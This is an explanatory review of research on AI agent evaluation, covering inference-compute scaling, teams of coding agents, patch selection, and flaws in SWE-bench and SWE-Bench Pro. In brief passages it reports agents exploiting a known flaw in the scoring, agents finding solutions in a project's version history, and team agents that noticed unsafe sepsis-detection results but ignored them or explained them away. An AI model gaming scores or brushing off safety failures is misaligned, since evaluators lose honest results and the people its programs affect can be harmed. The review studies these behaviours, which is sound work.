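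SWE-Bench Pro can gain 14 points from resubmission and almost nothing from a larger budget because resubmission can turn a failure into a success well before 16 million tokens. For example, an agent might submit a faulty change after 3 million tokens, another after 5 million and a working one after 7 million. Raising the cap to 30 million would not change that result. Agents that hadn't succeeded by 16 million tokens had mostly stopped producing new answers. Without feedback, 92% of SWE-Bench Pro attempts ended because the agent kept repeating its answer, and 8% reached the cap. On TerminalBench, 34% reached the cap, which is consistent with that benchmark's curves still rising at that point.

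Some of HealthBench's 14-point gain from resubmission could be grading noise. A small model graded the answers, and its scores differed from the consensus of two stronger models by a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Only the best of several submissions counts, which favours answers that the grader overrated. The team argues that errors in both directions cancel out, but this selection keeps them from cancelling as they would in an average. Grading error isn't a serious problem on Humanity's Last Exam, where the same grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

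### Reach, reliability and efficiency

Newer models had higher curves on most benchmarks. A model's curve can be higher because it solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or solves them with fewer tokens. The team separated these three causes as follows.

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, which excludes most lucky successes.
- Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within reach.
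- Efficiency is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve those tasks.

If an older model solves four of ten tasks at least twice and a newer one solves seven, reach has risen from 40% to 70%. The team fitted regressions that account for task difficulty. The coefficients give the difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solved task |
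|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | no clear change |
| Cyber CTFs | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |

AISI's team concludes that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. Reach did improve more consistently, rising on all six benchmarks while token use fell on only four. But percentage-point gains and token savings can't be compared directly in size, and using a quarter of the tokens on the CTF tasks is a substantial gain. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, so comparing token use across all tasks can hide savings. On the CTF tasks, that comparison did not hide a larger saving, since the saving was 60% on the 27 tasks that every model could solve.

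The lack of a clear change on FrontierMath is weak evidence because it is based on few problems. In Epoch AI's comparison, a later model matched an earlier one on FrontierMath with about a ninth of the output tokens. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

The team compared giving a model one attempt at a SWE-Bench Pro task with a budget of 30 million tokens against giving it ten separate attempts with 3 million tokens each. They counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

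At the caps, ten short attempts did better on average than one long attempt on every benchmark. The rate rose from 42 to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50 to 78% on HealthBench, where the noisy grading again favours more tries. The gains were much smaller elsewhere, at 6 points on TerminalBench and about 3 on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On those three benchmarks, splitting the budget helped only near the cap. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, ten attempts beat one only once the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens. An agent with 300,000 tokens to understand and repair a large program will often run out before it makes useful progress.

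Newer models benefited less from splitting the token budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. This is encouraging for long projects, since it suggests that these models made better use of a long run than of a series of fresh starts.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of parallel scaling. Both sides had the same token allowance, but a single agent that starts to repeat itself stops early and leaves the rest unused, while ten agents can each use their own allowance. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds also assumes that somebody can identify the successful attempt.

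### Finding an answer and choosing it

The main curves make the same assumption, that an oracle can pick out the correct answer. Without one, a user who receives six different answers may not know that the fourth is right. AISI checked how much this mattered in the no-feedback condition by crediting only the first or only the last submission in each attempt. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept correct answers once they had them. The findings on serial and parallel scaling did not change. A small pilot suggested that having another model choose among the answers could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

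Later work shows that models can choose badly among their own attempts. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five cheap reasoning models on 100 programming problems each. With one attempt per problem, the models solved 419 of the 500. When each model wrote three programs per problem and picked one itself, the total fell to 376. Many of the losses occurred because the selection step returned no usable choice, and keeping the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. Selecting a program by running all three on the examples supplied with each problem, instead of asking the model, gave 453 at lower cost.

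Yang and colleagues found that extra compute brought agents little benefit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 49% of a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps in a single run, and 34% when it stopped every two steps to review its own work. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 93% in one run without extra procedures. Several of the weaker models failed to follow the more complicated procedures at all, so their results reflect their ability to use a harness more than the value of extra compute.

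*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct challenge. It tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Whenever an agent tried to finish, the harness prompted it to continue until it had filled a set amount of context. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, though for some agents it fell from the start. Making four attempts instead of one raised the chance of at least one correct answer by about half, but agents got only part of that gain when choosing among their own attempts.

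The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues required the agent to end with the right answer, whereas AISI counted a success if the agent had found it at any point. Li and colleagues' main method also kept adding to the same context, with budgets up to 128,000 tokens in one search test, while AISI used compaction and allowed millions of tokens. Summarising the history did not remove the plateau when Li and colleagues tried it on two models, but both were older than most of AISI's. Li and colleagues' result is a good reason not to read AISI's curves as the success rate a user would get.

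Whether extra tokens help seems to depend largely on whether the task itself provides feedback. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared methods at equal token budgets on 15 hard coding tasks. With 5,000 tokens, an agent that ran its code and reacted to the results passed 93%, compared with 78% for the best of several separate attempts and 73% for reasoning alone. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) has agents arrange scattered information into a hierarchy, which they cannot check by running a test. Neither higher reasoning effort nor combining three runs raised GPT-5.6 Terra's average score on this task. Using the answer key to choose the best of the three runs would have added 4.5 points.

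How much an oracle's help should count depends partly on whether similar feedback is available in practice. AISI's team says that telling an agent whether its answer is correct is realistic where a program can check the work, as with code and formal proofs, and less so for open-ended expert questions. Even for code, though, the harness told the agent the result of the benchmark's hidden tests, which a programmer fixing a new bug does not have.

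The team accepts that 12 FrontierMath problems are too few for firm conclusions, and that newer models may have seen some of them in training because the problems are public. It deliberately used a simple harness and regards the results as a conservative lower bound on what extra inference compute can achieve. That seems right for raw ability, because a better harness could let the agent plan, branch or check its work. The results are less clearly a lower bound for practical use, where an answer that the agent found but later discarded would not count.

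### Reporting scores by budget

The team recommends publishing the whole curve, along with the rules on resubmission and feedback, and comparing models over the same wide range of budgets. But of the 61 published sources it reviewed, including model announcements and leaderboards, 42 gave no token limit.

Even the ranking of two models can mislead if the token limit isn't reported. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four small or older models on school mathematics and other questions. With 256 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B scored 62% on the school problems and GPT-OSS 20B scored 49%. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led with 95%. These budgets are tiny for agents, and at low limits a model can lose just because the limit cut off its answer. But a larger budget does not automatically favour the model that uses more of it. On circuit-layout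 tasks in *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 35 million.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, discusses AISI's curves in a note on measuring ability. It plots score against expenditure for both people and agents, and usually draws the agents' curve as flattening sooner. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also finds a plateau for models from every release period it examined. It estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute. It also finds that larger models gain more from each token on long, hard tasks, so a big token budget is a poor substitute for a better model on those tasks.

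Measuring how a model performs across the full range of token budgets is expensive. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues describe an evaluation that allows nearly 27 billion tokens per model, with five runs of up to 50 million tokens on each of 107 tasks. They explain the smooth overall curve task by task. A model tends to succeed at each task within a fairly narrow range of token counts, on a logarithmic scale, and a larger budget covers more of these ranges. Using this pattern, they could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that saves money by ending tests once the estimates are precise or stable enough. Long runs are still necessary with either method, because Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would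 solve.

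## Parallel agent teams: many attempts against one large team

AISI found that ten short attempts usually beat one long attempt with the same total budget, although newer models gained less from splitting the budget. The agents in that comparison worked alone. Agents can also work in teams, so someone running a hundred agents has to decide how to group them.

### How repeated attempts add up

If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

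$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

An agent that solves a task 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. But typically only two or three of the 50 results will be right, so a user who picks one at random still has only a 5% chance of getting a correct result. The extra attempts help only if a verifier can find a correct one.

The formula works for a single task but greatly overestimates success when applied to an average over many tasks. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance per attempt on each of half its tasks and never solves the others. Its average success rate is 5%, but 50 attempts at each task will solve just under half of them.

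Real coding tasks behave more like this second case. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports an early test on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from Python projects, in which an agent built on an open DeepSeek model attempted each issue 250 times. One attempt solved 15.9% of the issues, and 250 attempts produced at least one correct solution for 56%, although a user would still have to pick it out. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt. If every issue had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 50 attempts would have solved almost all of them. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) later fitted a power law to the same runs, in which the share of issues left unsolved after $k$ attempts shrinks as $k^{-0.12}$, so doubling the number of attempts removes only about 8% of the remaining failures.

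Many tasks have graded results, such as the speed of a program. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ attempts is

$$\mu + \sigma a_N$$

where $a_N$ is about 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 10 attempts averages about 65 and the best of 100 about 75. The last 90 attempts add less than the first 10 did.

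### A hundred agents, grouped three ways

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to use 100 agents. The agents can all work alone, form one team of 100, or form ten separate teams of ten. In each case, a verifier scores the submissions and the best one counts.

The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, running in OpenAI's Codex harness. It attempted 12 tasks, including writing fast GPU programs, completing formal proofs and attacking a browser. Each agent worked for 12 hours (six on the browser task), and on most tasks it could get its work scored along the way. Teammates had separate working environments but shared a forum, where they could post results or whole solution files. They had no manager or assigned roles, and they did not have to read the forum or post to it.

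The table shows eight of the tasks. Higher scores are better, but each task has its own scale.

| Task | Best of 10 lone agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 lone agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete missing proofs | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Classify nodes in a graph | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Locate a source of groundwater pollution | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
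| Speed up an attention layer on a GPU | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Exploit a browser | 4.98 | 5.40 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| Place advertisements on a grid | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Choose which data to label | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| Generate tokens with one GPU program | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

With 100 agents, teams of ten beat lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, by 27% on average. Much of that average comes from the proof task, where the gain was 188%; the median gain was about 13%. Sharing probably helped so much on the proof task because an agent can add a teammate's finished proof to its own file and move on to the next gap.

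Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 agents on only four tasks, partly because of the hardware it required. Ten teams of ten beat the single team on all four, by 8 to 30%, and on two of them the single team did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. Ten agents was not always the best team size, though. On the graph task, two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score of 100.

These results come from few team runs. Each task had only 10 or 11 teams of ten, so the score for ten teams is essentially the best score any of them achieved, and one lucky team could raise it a lot. The team of 100 ran only once or twice per task. Its forum index showed only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts, while smaller teams saw the full list, so the forum's design may explain some of its weakness.

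The comparison also equalizes agent-hours rather than tokens. Depending on the task, team members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as lone agents, so a customer paying by the token would see a smaller advantage from teams. Selecting the best of many results can also mean selecting one that cheated, as Snell and colleagues found with their verifier. Wang and colleagues had to exclude runs on two GPU tasks in which agents reached a known exploit in the scoring.

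### Why small teams won

The formula for the best of $N$ attempts explains much of the result. A team counts as one attempt, so if a team of $k$ agents has mean score $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the three ways to use 100 agents give

$$\mu_1 + 2.51\,\sigma_1, \qquad \mu_{10} + 1.54\,\sigma_{10}, \qquad \mu_{100}$$

Lone agents gain the most from picking the best attempt, because the best of 100 is far better than their average, but that average is low. A single large team makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from selection. Ten teams do better on average than lone agents and still allow the best of ten attempts to be picked.

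On the graph task, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula predicts a best score of about 81.7 from 100 of them. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, which gives a predicted best score of 92.1 from ten teams. The measured best scores were 81.5 for the lone agents and 95.1 for the teams. If the standard deviations were equal, the teams' mean would need to be only about one standard deviation higher for ten teams to have a higher expected best score than 100 lone agents.

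On nine of the 12 tasks, the model correctly predicted whether teams or lone agents would win. It works badly when scores are far from normally distributed. On the attention task, for example, many lone agents got stuck just below a score of 12, while the formula predicted that the best of 100 would reach about 15.5.

The table's first two columns both use ten agents, and one team beat the best of ten lone agents on eight of the 12 tasks. This suggests that a team's higher mean doesn't come only from making ten attempts. The posts suggest that sharing work also helped. Agents mostly reported what they had tried and how it scored, including failures, which could save their teammates from repeating them. They also copied good solutions quickly. In one team of nine working on the groundwater task, six of the eight teammates resubmitted a new best solution within ten minutes, and eight of the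 nine agents finished with the same score. Wang and colleagues think this copying helps a small team but makes a large one settle on a single approach too early.

Giving one agent more time helped far less. On the graph task, extending the session from six to 12 hours raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. The better result from two agents working separately for six hours each was 57.6, and a team of two reached 57.4, so with only two agents the gain came from the second attempt, not from sharing.

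### Small models in teams against a stronger model

Wang and colleagues also spent the same amount on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model older than GPT-6 Astra. On the proof task, one Sol agent beat one Qwen team. But eight Qwen teams cost as much as five Sol agents, and the best Qwen team scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the best Sol agent. Extra Sol runs did little to raise the best score because Sol's scores varied little between runs.

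Eight tasks had enough Sol runs for this comparison, and the Qwen teams won four of them. Wang and colleagues based Qwen's cost on its share of rented GPUs, about $18 per agent, and Sol's on OpenAI's token prices. With both priced by the token, the Qwen teams won six.

The Sol agents all worked alone, so the comparison doesn't show how well a team of Sol agents would do. A stronger model may gain less from teams. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on eight tasks, teams clearly helped on the groundwater task and on two GPU tasks. Teams and lone agents tied throughout on three tasks. Lone agents did slightly better on the proofs, and on the browser task they led until both methods reached the maximum score.

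### Teams with a lead agent

A month earlier, *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which a lead agent hands out work and combines the results. The study used the 200 tasks of ProgramBench. In each task, an agent gets a working program and its documentation, but no source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests then score the new program.

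A lone Sol agent with instructions to plan, implement and verify scored 57.7 out of 100 and cost $0.38 per task. When a lead agent could assign all three jobs to workers and waited for their results, the team scored 63.1 and cost $2.29. When workers only helped with planning, the team scored 63.4 and cost $1.12. Planning mostly means running the original program to learn what it does, which several agents can do at once without interfering with each other.

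Planning workers could also run on Luna, a much cheaper model in the same family as Sol. A Sol lead that didn't wait for its Luna planners achieved 47.5% of the gain of an all-Sol planning team for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna workers wrote code instead, the team did worse than Sol alone. Adding planners kept helping up to 16 workers, but adding coders or checkers beyond four did not help. The lead ran the original program only five or six times for its final check, whether it was combining modules from two workers or sixteen.

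The two studies' results on managers seem to conflict. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an agent that assigned all the work, teams of ten did worse than both forum teams and lone agents on the three tasks tested. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn from each other only through it. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, less than the average forum team.

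However, Samway and colleagues compared a team with one lone agent, not with several, and a managed team that beats one agent could still lose to the best of ten. Their figures allow a rough estimate of a fairer comparison. Three lone Sol attempts cost $1.14, about the same as the planning team. Two such attempts at the same task differed by 6.6 points on average, so if scores are spread symmetrically around the mean, the best of three would be about 5 points above it, or close to 63. That would nearly match the team's score, provided someone can identify the best attempt. Agents could do some of this selection themselves by comparing each copy with the original program.

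The studies agree that a team can beat a single agent and that adding members eventually stops helping. Samway and colleagues' results are much weaker evidence that a team beats separate attempts at the same cost. Samway and colleagues also found no benefit from letting agents message each other while working. Messaging barely changed Sol's score, and it lowered the scores of all-Luna teams by several points. Most messages were status reports to a lead that would receive the workers' results anyway. In Wang and colleagues' study, forum posts gave every member measured scores and reusable solutions, which may explain why communication helped there.

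### Choosing without reliable tests

When programmers have no hidden tests to identify the right patch (a set of changes to the code), they can ask agents to write tests. But if an agent's patch fails that agent's test, either the patch or the test could be wrong. *TEX* (Gokul, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running every agent's test on every agent's patch.

1. Four agents read the same bug report. Each writes a patch and a test that should fail on the original code and pass once the bug is gone.
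2. The system runs all four tests on all four patches, which gives a grid of 16 passes and failures.
3. Each agent sees how its test did on every patch and how its patch did on every test. A test that fails on every patch is probably too strict, and a patch that fails most tests probably doesn't fix the bug.
4. The agents revise their work, and the cycle runs three times.
5. To choose a final test, the system discards any that pass on the original code, then takes the one that passes on the most patches.

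Gokul and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. On a benchmark for writing tests that reproduce reported bugs, a single agent succeeded 77.4% of the time. One round of cross-checking raised this to 84.1%, and three rounds with the final vote raised it to 86.4%. The full procedure costs 12 times as much as one agent. Two thirds of that cost comes from the second and third rounds, which improved the average test very little.

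For fixing the bugs themselves, cross-checking raised the success rate only from 57.8% to 59.8%. At least one of the four final patches was correct for 67.9% of the bugs, so perfect selection would have added another 8 points. The 2-point gain is uncertain because these figures come from single runs.

Voting fails when most agents make the same mistake. Suppose the perfect-square function wrongly rejects 0, and four agents fix that. Three also use the decimal root, which fails on 10¹⁶ + 1, and test only 0 and some small numbers. Their tests pass on all four patches. The fourth agent uses the integer root and includes 10¹⁶ + 1 in its test, which passes only on its own patch. The vote then discards the one test that would have caught the remaining bug. Gokul and colleagues themselves warn that cross-checking can't correct a blind spot that all the agents share, and that selection by agreement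 can reinforce a common error.

Choosing by agreement is still better than choosing at random. Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, chose among four patches without running any tests. The models they used activate only some of their components for each token, and the method favours the patch whose activation pattern is most similar to those of the others. Across six combinations of model and reasoning effort, it raised the share of fixed bugs from 44.9% with a random choice to 48.2%. Choosing the patch whose text was most similar to the others gave 48.0%, so using the activation patterns was barely better than comparing the text.

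### Agents in teams check less

When agents divide a project, each one can finish its part without anyone testing the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving the same job to one agent and to a team with a manager and eight coders. The manager split the job into eight modules, and the coders could not talk to each other.

In one task, agents built programs that decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to at most $1,000. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so each program had to compromise on at least one.

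Teams usually built less safe programs than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. Testing a single agent is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of the same model will behave.

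Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams using Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Some team members who noticed the problem ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after the social psychology finding that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present.

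They then tried several remedies. The table shows how much each one increased the share of sepsis cases caught compared with the basic team, averaged over the five models. The last column shows how much of that increase remains after a regression accounts for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Improvement (points) | Remaining (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Group chat | 13 | 3 |
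| One coder responsible for safety | 26 | 6 |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Both safety lead and specification | 32 | 12 |

The three behaviours account for most of the single agent's advantage. This doesn't prove that they caused it, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed how the agents behaved.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work, and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to edit any file. The specification seems to have worked differently from the safety lead, since it made the agents' decisions more cautious without making them test more. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that they were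 personally responsible for the whole system.

The combined remedy also worked best on the recommender, although Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below a single agent. Testing, noticing and fixing explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage on this task, and that share was not statistically significant, so diffusion of responsibility is a less convincing explanation here.

The two goals conflicted, so a lower safety score partly reflects a different choice and not just worse programming. For ordinary coding projects, it is more relevant that agents responsible for one module often never ran the whole program. A team formalising a mathematical proof can run a proof checker on the combined result, but most software projects depend on somebody deciding to test the combined program.

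## SWE-bench and FrontierCode: passing tests and being merged

Much software work consists of single changes to existing programs. On GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, a user describes a bug or a missing feature in an issue. A programmer then submits a patch as a pull request. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, reads it and either merges it into the code base or asks for changes. Having maintainers review thousands of patches would take far too long, so the best-known benchmarks for coding agents check patches with tests instead.

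### Building a SWE-bench task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each fix, and dropped any pull request that didn't make at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

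One of the tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites.

1. The issue points out that Django's login function makes a pointless database query when it receives no username.
2. The programmer who originally fixed this added two lines, which make the function stop at once if the username or password is missing.
3. The agent gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It sees neither the fix nor the tests.
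4. The agent finds the login function, edits it and submits a patch.
5. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests. To catch this bug, a test has to call the function without a username and fail if Django queries the database. Further tests check that the rest of the program still works, and the agent gets credit only if every test passes.

This fix is short even for SWE-bench, where human fixes change an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files. The code bases average 438,000 lines, so a large part of the job is finding the right place to edit.

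### From 2% to 80%

In the first tests by Jimenez and colleagues, a search program picked out files that seemed relevant to the issue, and the model wrote a patch without running anything, so it was not working as an agent. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. It solved only 4.8% even when it was given exactly the files that the human fix had changed.

Agents that could explore and run the code did much better, and by 2024 the best system solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of more self-contained tasks. Some of the remaining tasks were unfair, with vague descriptions or tests that rejected good fixes. So OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. According to METR, leading models solved 40 to 52% of these in early 2025. By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%, but it had risen only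 6 points in six months.

This benchmark measures a fairly narrow skill. Epoch AI describes it as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a small set of well-known projects.

### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines why progress had slowed. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

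The most common flaw was tests that required details missing from the issue. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem but names the function differently fails. Other tests checked features the issue didn't describe. The original fix for a task from the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues, but the benchmark describes only one of them and tests all three.

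The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the leading models were already within 3 points of that. OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with, so the share of flawed tasks among the other 362 is probably lower. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 issues, and they found that only one of the issues had a valid patch that the tests had rejected, though that sample was small and also not random.

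OpenAI's second reason was contamination, which means that a model has been trained on the test problems or their solutions. SWE-bench uses public code, which developers also use to train models. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the number of the Django task above and part of the issue's title, the model named the right file and function and wrote out the two-line fix. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

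Contamination can also hide faults in the tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination adds to a score, and a model that recalls a fix under questioning might also have been able to solve the task without remembering it. But nobody can tell from a score of 80.9% how much of it comes from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed".

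### SWE-Bench Pro

At the time, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its tasks are longer and more realistic, and some come from private code that is less likely to be in models' training data. When OpenAI questioned models about these tasks, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

The top score on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit and withdraws the company's recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Coding agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty.

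Agents must be passing some of the broken tasks, because no model could score much above 70% if agents always failed them. The engineers found that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks have the opposite fault to pylint's, with tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. In other cases a model may guess what the hidden tests require. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes repairs to the benchmark's setup, which had also let agents find solutions in the project's version history.

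These faults may partly explain why AISI's agents gained almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro from budgets above 16 million tokens, since more computation does little to help an agent pass tests for something it was never told to build.

### What maintainers did with patches that passed

Even if the tests were repaired, passing them would not show that a project would want the code. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of SWE-bench Verified projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-generated patches for 95 issues. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Sonnet 4.5. METR's main analysis uses the 265 patches that had passed the tests.

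METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which are in their own code bases. They reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they normally would, except that they couldn't run the usual automatic checks. They could accept each patch or request changes. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

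They accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treats this as a measure of how inconsistent reviewing is, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted score is

$$\frac{0.34}{0.68} = 50\%$$

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores. METR summarizes this as roughly half of the passing patches being unfit to merge. Without the adjustment, maintainers accepted only a third to a half as many patches as passed the tests. The agents had no chance to make the changes the maintainers asked for, so The Decoder overstated the result when it reported that about half of the passing patches would "never" get into the code base.

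The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. The patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor in style or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. More of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests than its predecessor's, but maintainers also found more that didn't fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 turned many test failures into patches whose only problem was code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 improved the quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Claude models.

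METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time. This was about 50 minutes when the tests judged success and 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Both numbers are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, but METR considers the large gap between them solid. It found only weak evidence that maintainers' scores are rising more slowly than test scores. All five models are now more than a year old, so the study is better evidence about tests than about current agents.

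### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether a maintainer would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, from June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. They also specified what a patch would need before they would merge it.

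These criteria go well beyond hidden tests of the program's behaviour. The agent has to write its own tests, which the grader runs on the original code. They should fail there, since a test that passes on the broken program has missed the bug. Other checks limit which files and how many lines the patch may change. A language model judges readability and whether the code follows the project's conventions. To avoid faults like pylint's, another model can adapt the hidden tests to the names the agent chose.

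Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on, and the rest affect only the score. If $c_i$ is 1 when a patch meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_i$ is that criterion's weight, then

$$\text{score} = B \times \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $B$ is 1 if the patch meets every blocker and 0 otherwise. A patch that meets all the blockers but loses a fifth of the weight on style scores 80%. One that misses a single blocker scores nothing, however good the rest is.

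Lu and colleagues give an example from a C++ project. The agent has to create a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it wherever the program prints a warning. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and printed the others directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where the helper sends its output, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch fails, although it would have passed an ordinary test of the program's output.

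Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning that the agent should do what a careful programmer would work out from the request and the code. For instance, if the prompt reports a bug in one function and a related function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. In 80% of tasks the reference solution differs from the one the project originally merged, so a memorised fix is less likely to be enough.

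| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
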